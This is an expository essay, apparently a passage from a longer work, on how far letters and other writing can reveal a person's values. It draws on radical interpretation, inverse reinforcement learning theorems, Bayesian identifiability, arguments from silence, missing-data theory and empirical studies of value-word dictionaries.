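A reader who takes the sentence at face value is right only about the first son. A private diary might expose the flatterer if he is franker there than in his letters, though how much private writing differs from public writing is an empirical question. A diary wouldn't expose the self-deceived son, who would write the same thing there and mean it. His conduct might expose him, for example if he stops sending money whenever his family can't know who sent it. But relying on this evidence assumes that his conduct is a better guide to his values than his words.

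A reader's assumption about the writer's sincerity can affect her conclusion more than the sentence itself does. Suppose she first thinks love is three times as likely a motive as a wish for approval, and expects 90 percent of loving sons to write such a sentence. If she thinks 30 percent of approval-seeking sons would write it too, the sentence raises her odds in favor of love to nine to one. If she thinks 90 percent would, her odds stay at three to one.

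### Solving for beliefs, desires and meanings together

Philosophers met a more extreme version of this problem in the study of language. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". To test the guess, he has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether people agree, but he doesn't yet know their word for yes. They answer "evet" or "yok". To find out which means yes, Quine suggests that he repeat their own remarks back to them and take the usual response as yes. This works only if people agree with what they have just said. If they didn't, he would swap yes and no, which is the same mistake as taking a person's wishes for his aversions.

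Quine argued that two translation manuals could each fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still give countless sentences conflicting meanings. He added that translations of a sentence can differ less when it depends more directly on what the speaker sees and hears. By that standard, translations of a remark about rain can differ fairly little. Translations of "I did my duty" can differ much more, because no particular sight or sound prompts it, and a reader looking for values cares most about this kind of sentence.

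The problem remains even when writer and reader share a language. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that "all understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes* entry). *Radical interpretation* is working out what someone believes and means without knowing either in advance. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter looks for a theory that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry divides the principle into coherence, which concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world.

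Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, added desires to the problem. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move and what sounds he would make in other circumstances, and asked what would then settle Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He proposed six constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, with allowance for his evidence and upbringing |
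| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

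Rationalization excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, because neither gives Karl a good reason for anything he does. It doesn't exclude the greedy planner, under which Karl values each of his actions for its own sake and so has a good reason for all of them. Charity excludes the greedy planner because hardly anybody has such values.

Lewis and the two computer scientists therefore agree that an interpreter needs more than behaviour, but they differ over the status of what she adds. Lewis thought that the constraints come from common sense and implicitly define belief and desire. On his view, someone who describes Karl as longing for ruin and always acting against his longing is misusing the word "longing". Lewis also refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he wrote, he would only conclude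 that a constraint was missing. He called this a credo and had no proof of it.

The constraints give less help with values than with beliefs. Manifestation allows an exception where Karl has a special reason for "deception or secrecy", and a son writing to people whose approval he wants has such a reason. Lewis also thought there should be a corresponding principle for desires, but couldn't see how to state it. The interpreter must therefore rely largely on charity, which favours the interpreter's own values. Under Lewis's version, interpreters assume that they and Karl share roughly the same basic values and that most of their differences in desire come from different beliefs. Lewis allows for differences in upbringing, such as whether Karl was taught to like raw eel. But a modern biographer who applies the principle to a Saxon farmhand of 1850 still assumes some of the values she is trying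 to discover.

### A belief in place of a desire

Desires and beliefs produce actions together, so two perfectly rational people with opposite desires can act the same way if their beliefs also differ. Suppose a letter reports that the emigrant has paid for his brother Wilhelm's passage to America. Perhaps he wants Wilhelm to prosper (1 if he does, −1 if he fails) and thinks he has an 80 percent chance. Paying then has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for him. Or perhaps he has always hated Wilhelm and wants him to fail (1 if he fails, −1 if he prospers), and he believes that four in five newcomers fail in the mills. The expected value of paying is again 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

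In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

Seeing Alice play when she knew what Bob held would help. Similarly, a reader could look for a letter written when the emigrant's beliefs were plain. If he had just reported that half the mill hands were out of work and then urged Wilhelm to come at once, the charitable interpretation would be harder to maintain. But the reader would have to trust his report about the mill. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside Alice's head for the procedure she follows, but warn that the observer would still have to work out what each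 part of it stands for. This isn't possible for a letter writer who has died.

### What people share, and what data can teach

People often agree when they judge each other's motives, even though the theorem implies that behaviour fits every motive. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Nobody has written these assumptions down in full, but a reader can use them without being able to state them.

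*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) supports starting from a prior based on what people have in common. Lewis compared Karl, the person being interpreted, to a faulty pocket calculator. We interpret the calculator's internal states by what they mean in other calculators of the same model, even if the fault makes this one behave oddly. Likewise, the right interpretation of Karl is the one he receives under the scheme that works best for human beings in general. This explains how an unusual man could want fame without acting like it.

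Agreement among readers is weaker evidence when the writer comes from a different culture or period. Two modern biographers who agree about a nineteenth-century farmhand may do so only because they share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. People within one culture also disagree. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

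A second reply is that data could reveal how a person reasons. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who explains her behaviour by impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. To avoid assuming the wrong bias, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the planner, the process that turns goals into actions.

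They tested this on simulated agents that moved around small mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and each type also had a version that made random mistakes. The researchers inferred each agent's rewards and calculated how much of the best possible total someone would earn by pursuing them:

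| What the method assumed | Average share of the best possible total |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent follows the noisy choice formula | 79.7% |
| Known rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| No known rewards, but a planner that starts out near-rational | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor a near-rational start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the method had known rewards or a near-rational starting point. Without either, it recovered almost nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. Yet the model that best predicts what somebody will do can be the worst at identifying what they want. When the researchers moved the walls, the unaided version predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that started near-rational.

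The network also did not fully match exact calculation. For a perfect planner, an exact model of its reasoning recovered 98 percent of the best total, while the two methods that learned the planner with help recovered 87 and 88 percent.

A biographer could borrow the method that uses known rewards. Some of her subject's aims are fairly certain, such as relieving a toothache or getting rid of a debt collector. She can study how well he pursued those aims and use what she learns to infer aims that are less clear. This assumes that he reasoned about his family in the same way as he reasoned about pain and debt. Shah and colleagues think it reasonable that people plan in the same way for variations of one task, but they call the assumption strong because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

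A bias can even help a reader infer someone's preferences, if the reader knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues describe a person near a dangerous hole who could go for either of two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for their preferred one, which reveals their preference.

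### When the model of the writer is slightly wrong

No reader will have a perfect model of a writer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined mathematically whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. They measured the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0, where the function ranks all policies as the true one does, to 1, where it ranks them in reverse.

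Some wrong assumptions about how a person chooses are harmless. A reader who uses the noisy choice formula with the wrong value for consistency, *b*, still ranks every policy correctly, because *b* affects only the scale. Skalse and Abate also prove that the formula identifies the best policy for anyone who takes every available action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. By contrast, if the reader assumes that people always choose optimally, any departure from that assumption can make the inference wrong.

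Mistakes about patience are far more serious. If the reader is even slightly wrong about the writer's discount factor, or about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, no method based on the usual models can guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large on this scale.

The mill worker who saves to buy a farm shows how this can happen. As before, spending is worth 1 to him, saving −2, the farm 10 and the voyage 7, but he now counts next year's rewards at 95 percent of their value. Saving for the farm totals −2 + 0.95 × 10 = 7.5, so he saves. A reader who thinks he counts them at 94 percent could explain his choice with very different rewards: 1 for spending, 938 for saving, −990 for the farm and −993 for the voyage. At 94 percent, saving then totals 938 − 0.94 × 990 = 7.4, which also beats spending. But at his true rate the total is 938 − 0.95 × 990 = −2.5, so anyone who used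 her rewards to advise him would tell him to spend. Her rewards add 940 to saving and subtract 1,000 from both the farm and the voyage, a potential-shaping change that cancels exactly at 94 percent but lowers the total for saving by 10 at 95 percent.

No sensible reader would propose those numbers. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might avoid the result, but the reader would have to be sure she wasn't excluding the true one. They also prove that slight errors in the observed behaviour can turn the inferred ranking almost upside down, for any model in which small changes in rewards produce small changes in behaviour. This proof has a similar weakness, because it relies on people who are close to indifferent about everything, and Skalse and Abate concede that such people are unlikely. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large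 errors but better models reduced them.

Improving the model is worthwhile in practice, even though an imperfect model comes with no guarantee, however accurate it is. These theorems cover only choices, while a reader of letters also has to model the audience and the writer's candour, and can be wrong about those too.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

All of this assumes that the writer had values before anyone tried to infer them. Some psychologists doubt this for many preferences. They think people construct an answer when asked, from whatever is on their minds at the time. If they are right, there is no earlier preference to recover in those cases.

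The experiment with social security numbers fits this view. A person whose price for a box of chocolates depends on an irrelevant number probably had no settled price beforehand. However, a price is a preference about one option, and someone with no fixed price for chocolate could still consistently care more about family than fame. A study by Schuman and Ludwig, which Armstrong and Mindermann also cite, addresses values more directly. It found that the order of survey questions could change how people assessed their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't simply adopt people's accounts of themselves, because those accounts depend on how the subject was raised.

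Letters are open to the same influence. A mother who asks her son "Do you still think of us?" will get a different letter than if she had asked "Are you getting on?" If he gives much the same answer to both questions over many years, it is reasonable to think he had a settled view. If his answer changes with the question each time, he may have had no view until he sat down to write.

The emigrant who never had to choose between his sister and his father could be such a person. He might have helped his sister if she had written first, but refused if his father had. No single ranking of love and approval would then explain what he would do in both cases. His letters would be consistent with ranking either one higher, even though he held neither ranking.

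Lewis allowed for this possibility. He held that a person's attitudes are indeterminate where the best schemes of interpretation conflict, but that one can still describe them in two ways. One can ascribe only what all the best schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them ascribes. A biographer following the first rule would write that the emigrant cared about his family and about their good opinion, without saying which mattered more. If she followed the second, she would write that each mattered more to him than the other.

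## What a short and selective record can settle

Suppose a biographer has a correct forward model of the emigrant and can assume he had settled values. She still has only the few dozen letters his family happened to keep, and they cover only situations he encountered.

### When a finite number of choices is enough

There is an encouraging theorem about finite evidence. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob two options at a time and notes which he takes. She never learns whether he would have been just as happy with the other. They prove that if she keeps choosing any preference that fits all his choices so far, her estimates still converge on his true preference, under three conditions:

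1. The options form a space in which some endless list of options comes as close as one likes to every option. Sums of money, bundles of goods and gambles over fixed prizes all qualify.
2. Alice considers only a *closed* set of *locally strict* preferences. Local strictness means that whenever Bob finds x at least as good as y, there are options very near x and y of which he definitely prefers the first. A set is closed if it contains every preference that its members approach.
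3. The experiments are *exhaustive*. The options she uses come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually offers every pair of them.

Local strictness rules out complete indifference, which would fit any choices. Requiring a closed set of preferences rules out a less obvious problem. Suppose Bob prefers larger sums between $0 and $1, and Alice never offers him exactly $0. His choices also fit preferences that rate $0 as highly as $1, if the rating drops steeply between $0 and the smallest sum she offers. However small the sums she tries, some preferences of this kind still fit. As the smallest sum shrinks, these preferences approach indifference between $0 and every other sum. That limit isn't locally strict, so a closed set of locally strict preferences can't contain them all.

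A second theorem allows for mistakes in Bob's choices, as long as he picks the option he prefers more often than not. Alice now draws the options independently and at random, in a way that covers the whole space and almost never produces a tie. Once she has seen enough of his choices, the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of them will very probably be close to the truth. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes to find it.

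Letters and posts break most of these conditions:

| What the theorems require | What happens in letters and posts |
|---|---|
| Options from every region of the space | The emigrant never has to choose between his sister and his father |
| Independent, random options | One choice leads to the next, and he decides which to report |
| Both options visible | He writes that he stayed at the mill, but often not what he turned down |
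| The preferred option wins more than half the time | A son who wants to please his mother may usually report the choice she would like |
| One fixed preference | His values may change over six years abroad |

A correct forward model, which describes how a person's values shape what he writes, can help a reader correct for some distortions in the record. For example, a reader who knows how much a son flatters his mother in his letters can allow for it. But the model can't add evidence from choices the son never faced.

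Strong assumptions about the form of someone's preferences can partly make up for poor coverage. Chambers and colleagues point out that if someone maximises expected utility, their choices within a small region of gambles determine their preferences over all gambles. A biographer could likewise assume that a man weighed family against money in the same way all his life, and infer many of his choices from a few.

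The theorems guarantee little about short records. For gambles over three prizes, and a chooser whose error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, halving the error in the estimate multiplies the number of choices required for the guarantee by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The required number is an upper bound, and far fewer choices may be enough in practice, but the theorem is not a reason to trust a ranking inferred from forty letters.

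### Two motives that always appear together

The emigrant's two possible motives show what happens when the record leaves a gap. Let *L* be how much he loves his family and *A* how much he wants their approval, both measured from the average person. Before reading, the biographer treats them as independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures her uncertainty. Both motives make him write affectionately and send money, so the letters depend only on their sum. It helps to replace *L* and *A* with

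S = (L + A)/√2 and D = (L − A)/√2

where dividing by √2 gives the sum and the difference a variance of 1 as well. Each letter shows S plus accidental noise with a variance of 4.

The *precision* is one divided by the variance, and under these assumptions precisions add. The biographer starts with a precision of 1 about S, and each letter adds 1/4. After three years of monthly letters, her precision is 1 + 36/4 = 10, so the variance of S is 0.1. The variance of D is still 1, because no letter depends on it. His love is L = (S + D)/√2, so its variance is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55.

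| Letters | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Variance of love, and of the wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 396 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last 360 letters in the table would take him thirty years to write, and they reduce the variance of each motive by less than 0.05. The variance would never fall below 0.5, however many letters home he wrote.

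One letter of another kind would lower the variance of love further than any number of additional letters home could. Suppose he tells a friend about a gift that his family could never trace to him, and this letter depends on D, with the same noise as the others. It would reduce the variance of D from 1 to 0.8 and that of love from 0.55 to 0.45. Engineers use similar reasoning to decide where to put sensors. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) separates directions in which the data greatly reduce the uncertainty from those in which the estimate still depends mainly on the prior, and recommends the second group as natural targets for new observations.

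Astronomers who infer the atmospheres of distant planets from their light often have fewer measurements than unknowns. *A Systematic Retrieval Analysis of Secondary Eclipse Spectra I* (2013) describes how they separate what the data contribute from what the prior contributes. They use an *averaging kernel*, a table of how much each estimate would change if each true quantity changed. The sum of its diagonal is the number of independent quantities that the data determine. Batalha and Wogan (2026) still recommend this measure in *Exoplanet Atmosphere Spectral Sensitivity Analysis with PICASO*. If the emigrant loved his family 1 unit more, the biographer's estimate of his love after 36 letters would rise by 0.45 on average, and her estimate of his wish for approval would rise by the same amount. The diagonal adds up to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, so the letters determine slightly less than one independent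 quantity, and she has two unknowns.

### Why a confident portrait may be mostly prior

The *null space* of a set of data consists of the changes that have no effect on the data. Adding 1 to the emigrant's love and subtracting 1 from his wish for approval changes none of his letters home, so the difference D lies in their null space. In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) call the null space of a medical scanner "invisible" to it. They also define a wider version that includes whatever affects the measurements so faintly that noise would make any estimate of it unstable.

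*Regularisation* means adding a rule that selects an answer when the data fit several equally well, or that makes an answer less sensitive to noise. A common rule favours small values by penalising an answer in proportion to L² + A². Suppose the 36 letters average 1.5 on the scale of S. With a penalty that matches the biographer's prior, the estimate of S shrinks to 1.35, and the estimates of love and the wish for approval are both 0.95. She might then write that the emigrant's love for his family and his wish for their approval were both stronger than most men's, and by the same amount. The letters support the total, but the equal split comes entirely from the rule.

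A biographer who is sure that the man cared about approval no more than average sets A to 0, and gets 1.74 for his love with a variance of only 0.18. A rival who sets L to 0 gets 1.74 for his wish for approval, also with a variance of 0.18. The two portraits fit the letters equally well. Each is much more confident than the portrait that allowed for both motives, where the variance was 0.55, but only because each biographer made an assumption that can't be checked against the letters.

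Florens and Simoni (2021) give the general result in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Once we know the part of the answer that the data identify, the data never change our beliefs about the rest. They add that a prior can link the two parts, so that evidence about one shifts beliefs about the other. Suppose people differ more in love than in their wish for approval, with prior variances of 1.5 and 0.5. The same 36 letters then give estimates of 1.43 for love and 0.48 for approval. The biographer's reason for favouring love may be a good one, but it is a fact about people in general. If she is wrong about how much people differ, these letters cannot correct the split.

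False detail can look convincing. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) cite a study of software that improves the images from shortened brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, yet the software introduced new artefacts in 84.8 percent of the image sequences. Some looked like possible disease in the temporal lobes until other scans of the same patients showed no lesions. Iagaru and colleagues prove that any method will insert small false details if its answers fit the data but span a sufficiently narrow range compared with everything else that fits, so such errors needn't be the fault of a particular program. They also prove a limit on how large false details can be when a method's answers are realistic and fit the data. Likewise, a realistic portrait of the emigrant that fits his letters can be badly wrong about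 his motives, but only within limits.

A language model can write a vivid portrait of a person from very little information. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that a model given little more than an age, a gender and an occupation still produced characters with distinctive personalities, and attributes this to associations the model had learned between descriptions and traits. If somebody adds ten of the person's letters to the description, the letters may shape the portrait a lot or hardly at all. A researcher can check by generating the portrait again without the letters and seeing what changes.

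A more cautious reader can report the whole range of answers that fit the record. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) notes that such conclusions don't depend on further assumptions about the prior, although a single set of probabilities can make use of an informative prior. For the emigrant, the cautious reader would report that his love and his wish for approval add up to about 1.9. A biographer can divide this total between the two, but should tell her readers what she assumed.

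### A topic that never comes up

Readers also infer values from what a writer left out. Suppose the emigrant never mentions religion in forty letters. The biographer starts with even odds that he cared about it. She estimates from similar collections that people who care about religion mention it in 5 percent of their letters, and other people in 1 percent. If the letters are independent, the chance of forty without a mention is 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13 for someone who cares and 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67 for someone who doesn't. Silence is therefore about five times as likely if he didn't care, and the chance that he did falls from 50 percent to about 16 percent.

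This conclusion is fragile. Exactly one mention in forty letters has a probability of 27 percent under either assumption, so a single reference to a sermon would put the chance back at 50 percent, and two would raise it to 84 percent. The biographer could reach any of these figures depending on which letters the family kept.

Silence about a subject is evidence that a writer didn't care about it only if a writer who cared would have been more likely to mention it. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there covers up any tracks he finds. Similarly, if all forty letters went to an uncle with whom nobody raised religion, they would not mention it regardless of what the emigrant believed, and the chance that he cared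 about it would stay at 50 percent.

Often the biographer won't know whether the topic was off limits with this uncle. If she thinks there is an even chance that it was, forty letters that don't mention it reduce the probability that he cared about it to 40 percent, not 16. More such letters don't help much, because they also make it more likely that the topic was off limits. After 400 of them the probability is back to almost 50 percent, and no number of them takes it below about 40. Forty letters to several people would be better evidence, since the topic is less likely to have been off limits with all of them.

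Stephens adds the requirement that someone has looked for the missing evidence. A biographer who searches a scanned collection for the word "God" may miss a man's references to God if he always wrote "Providence".

Historians have a more detailed test for judging a record's silence, by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, which Milstead describes in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. The test estimates how likely it is that, if something were true, the author would have noticed it, that he would have recorded it after noticing, and that the record would have survived. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that we would have the evidence. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the thing was false from 50 to 79 percent. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60 percent.

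Second-hand silence is even weaker evidence. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. Milstead points out that this argument assumes each man would have noticed the relevant fact, recorded it and left a record that survived, which makes six steps. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the chance that Papias did not know the Gospels again rises from 50 to about 79 percent. If each has a probability of 0.6, it rises only to about 51 percent. A biographer depends on the same six steps if she infers from a daughter's memoir that the father's lost diary never mentioned religion.

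### Letters that are gone

Suppose the emigrant wrote 72 letters in six years, and the biographer has the 40 that survive, of which 4 are bitter. The share of all 72 that were bitter depends on how the other 32 were lost. If damp destroyed them without regard to their contents, about a tenth of all his letters were bitter. If his mother burned only bitter letters, 36 of the 72 were bitter, or half. If somebody kept every bitter letter and threw out only cheerful ones, 4 of the 72 were bitter, or about 6 percent.

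Statisticians distinguish these cases by what the loss depended on, and *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) gives the standard terms. Data are *missing completely at random* if the loss had nothing to do with them, like the damage from damp. They are *missing at random* if the loss depended only on things we can still observe. This would be true if a fire destroyed most letters from before 1850, regardless of their tone, and we still knew the date of every letter he sent. Data are *missing not at random* if the loss depended on the missing contents, as when a mother burns the letters that hurt her. In that case, the observed data can't determine the quantity we want without further assumptions.

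The biographer also can't tell from the surviving letters which case she is in. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) describes mathematical constructions that replace one account of how data went missing with another while leaving the observed data unchanged. One of them gives, for every possible pattern of observed data, an explanation in which the loss was random in the second sense. So whatever his mother did, the biographer can always find an innocent explanation that fits the surviving letters perfectly.

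Outside evidence can narrow down what missing letters said and why they are missing. If the letters were numbered, the numbering shows where the gaps are. If the gaps cluster around the year of a quarrel over an inheritance, damp is unlikely to explain the losses. An apology in April for "what I wrote in March" reveals something about a lost letter, and replies from the writer's mother might too.

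### How much a text score can tell

Information theory measures how far such evidence could get in principle. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a researcher scores people's letters for benevolence and finds that the scores have a correlation *r* with how much the writers actually value it. For two jointly normal variables, *Noise Recycling* (2020), a paper on communication channels, gives the information that one carries about the other as

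I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

where the base of 2 gives the answer in bits. At r = 0.4 this is −½ log₂(0.84), or 0.13 bits.

| Correlation | Information in bits | Standard deviation left, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 0.975 | 2.17 | 22% |

The typical error in a guess is measured by the *standard deviation*, which is the square root of the variance. A score with a correlation of 0.4 reduces the typical error in a guess about someone's benevolence by only 8 percent. Unlimited letters home from the emigrant would do somewhat better. They would have a correlation of 0.71 with his love for his family, which corresponds to half a bit of information, but they would not change the probability that he is the son who mainly wants approval.

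Ranking all ten of Schwartz's values takes far more information. Ten values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and picking out one order takes log₂(3,628,800) = 21.8 bits if all are equally likely. Ten scores, each with a correlation of 0.4 with its own value, provide at most 10 × 0.126 = 1.3 bits, equivalent to narrowing 3.6 million possible orders to 1.5 million. For the total even to reach 21.8 bits, every score would need a correlation of about 0.975.

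Smaller questions are easier to answer. With the same scores, a reader will correctly pick which of two values a person ranks higher about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The calculation for ten values assumes that the values are independent, that each score depends only on its own value, and that the errors in different scores are unrelated. The first assumption is false under Schwartz's circle, because people who prize benevolence tend to prize universalism too. Some orders of the ten values are therefore more likely than others, and a reader who already knows which ones needs fewer than 21.8 bits from the text to identify a person's order.

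The formula also relies on values and scores being jointly normal. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) shows that it is exact in this case, but gives only a minimum if one variable is normal and the two are not jointly normal. The text could then carry more information than the correlation suggests. For instance, devout people and committed atheists might both write about religion often, while the indifferent rarely do. The number of mentions would correlate little with devotion but would still reveal something about it. Without any assumption of normality, the formula doesn't even give a minimum. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) shows that the information can be arbitrarily small at any given correlation.

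Longer records can provide more than one score per value. A poet's complete works contain far more than 21.8 bits, though most of those bits concern wording and subject matter rather than the order of the poet's values. If the errors in separate scores are independent, 36 scores that each have a correlation of 0.4 with a value carry 1.5 bits about it. This is much less than 36 times the 0.126 bits in a single score, because later scores partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. About a hundred scores for each of the ten values would bring the total to 21.8 bits. But the errors in scores from a son's letters to his mother aren't independent. If he sounded more dutiful than he was in every letter, averaging a hundred of them would leave the exaggeration intact.

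## Studies that compare people's writing with their questionnaire answers

The previous section used a hypothetical correlation of 0.4 between a score taken from someone's letters and what they value. Psychologists have measured such correlations by comparing scores taken from people's writing with the same people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaires, and most are well below 0.4.

### How often people talk about right and wrong

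One reason may be that people seldom put their standards into words. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the estimates averaged 21.5 percent. The researchers then studied short snippets of sound that a phone app had recorded at random through the day for 542 people. Coders read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7 percent. For private Facebook posts, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on about 7,000 hand-labelled posts. It marked 2.2 percent of 111,886 posts as having moral content.

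The coders defined moral talk broadly, counting a parent's threat of punishment, a remark that something looked disgusting, and "I love you too sweet pea." The Facebook figure is the less certain of the two because the people who labelled the training posts agreed only modestly on which were moral. But both figures are far below what people guessed, perhaps because moral conversations are easy to remember.

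Suppose someone leaves 120 Facebook posts of average length, or about 3,400 words. At a rate of 2.2 percent, two or three of the posts would contain moral language, and those posts would total about 75 words. If the posts are independent, there is a 7 percent chance that none would contain any. Just under a third of the moral posts in the study concerned care or harm, so there is a 44 percent chance that a record of this size would contain no post about either. The coders also distinguished fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and two or three posts are too few to rank five concerns. The 2.2 percent rate is an average, and someone who often argued about politics would leave more moral posts.

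Values cover more than morality, however. A man who writes about a climbing trip or a promotion may show that he values stimulation or achievement without saying anything about right and wrong.

### Counting value words

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues matched each of 1,068 English words to one of Schwartz's ten values. They assumed that people refer more often to the values that matter more to them, whether in hope or in fear, so both "safe" and "danger" count towards security. A person's score for a value is how often they use that value's words, adjusted for how many value words they use overall.

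They tried the list on two groups who had also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. The first group came from an earlier study, *Values in Words*, in which Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 people to write one essay about the values that guided their lives and another about what they had done in the past week. Word counts for seven of the ten values correlated with the questionnaire, at between 0.12 and 0.31. The second group was 1,339 Facebook users, who had written their updates without being prompted. Counts for six values correlated with the questionnaire in this group, at between 0.10 and 0.16. Counts for power, security and conformity did not correlate with it in either group.

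These correlations show how well the counts separate people on one value at a time. A biographer also wants the order of one person's values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested this by comparing each person's ten text scores with their ten questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. Some of this agreement arises because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so a stranger's scores would often fit fairly well too. Once the researchers removed the average profile, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.10. For comparison, they cite a study by Dobewall and colleagues in which somebody close to the person filled in the questionnaire on their behalf. Those correlations were 0.80 before removing the average profile and 0.66 after.

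Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, applied the same dictionary to stories by psychology students in New Zealand:

| What the students wrote | Students | Average words each | Average correlation across the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good experience and one great challenge | 106 | 490 | 0.07 |
| Seven memories central to their life story | 152 | 1,999 | 0.12 |
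| Stories about four ambiguous pictures | 150 | 304 | 0.01 |

The pictures showed scenes such as a boxer and a couple by a river. What the students made up about these strangers revealed almost nothing about the students' own values. The table's averages for the life stories come from raw scores. They fell to 0.02 and 0.09 when the researchers centred both measures to show each person's priorities.

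The topic of a story also affected which values seemed important. In the first study, achievement ranked second of the ten values by word count, but lower in the students' own ratings. Anyone who has to describe a great challenge will write about effort and success, whatever they care about most. An emigrant's letters home probably have a similar bias, since his family will want to know how he is getting on.

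In Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, the language was Chinese.

The researchers translated the dictionary of value words, added synonyms until it held 8,906 words, and asked 230 people to write briefly about their guiding principles and about activities they wanted to pursue. Their program subtracted value words in negated sentences, so that "I don't think integrity is important" would not count in favour of conformity. Scores from the writing correlated with the questionnaire answers for only five of the ten values, at between 0.14 and 0.19.

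### Which values show in writing

The next table sets the results side by side. The life-story figures combine the first two New Zealand studies.

| Value | Clear correlation in the English essays? | New Zealand life stories | Chinese writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Yes | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Stimulation | Yes | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Power | No | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Benevolence | Yes | 0.12 | 0.16 |
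| Tradition | Yes | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Achievement | Yes | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Hedonism | Yes | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Self-direction | Yes | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Conformity | No | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Security | No | 0.01 | −0.11 |

With samples of this size, a correlation below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The results at either end are more consistent, with universalism and stimulation showing in all three kinds of writing and security and conformity in none.

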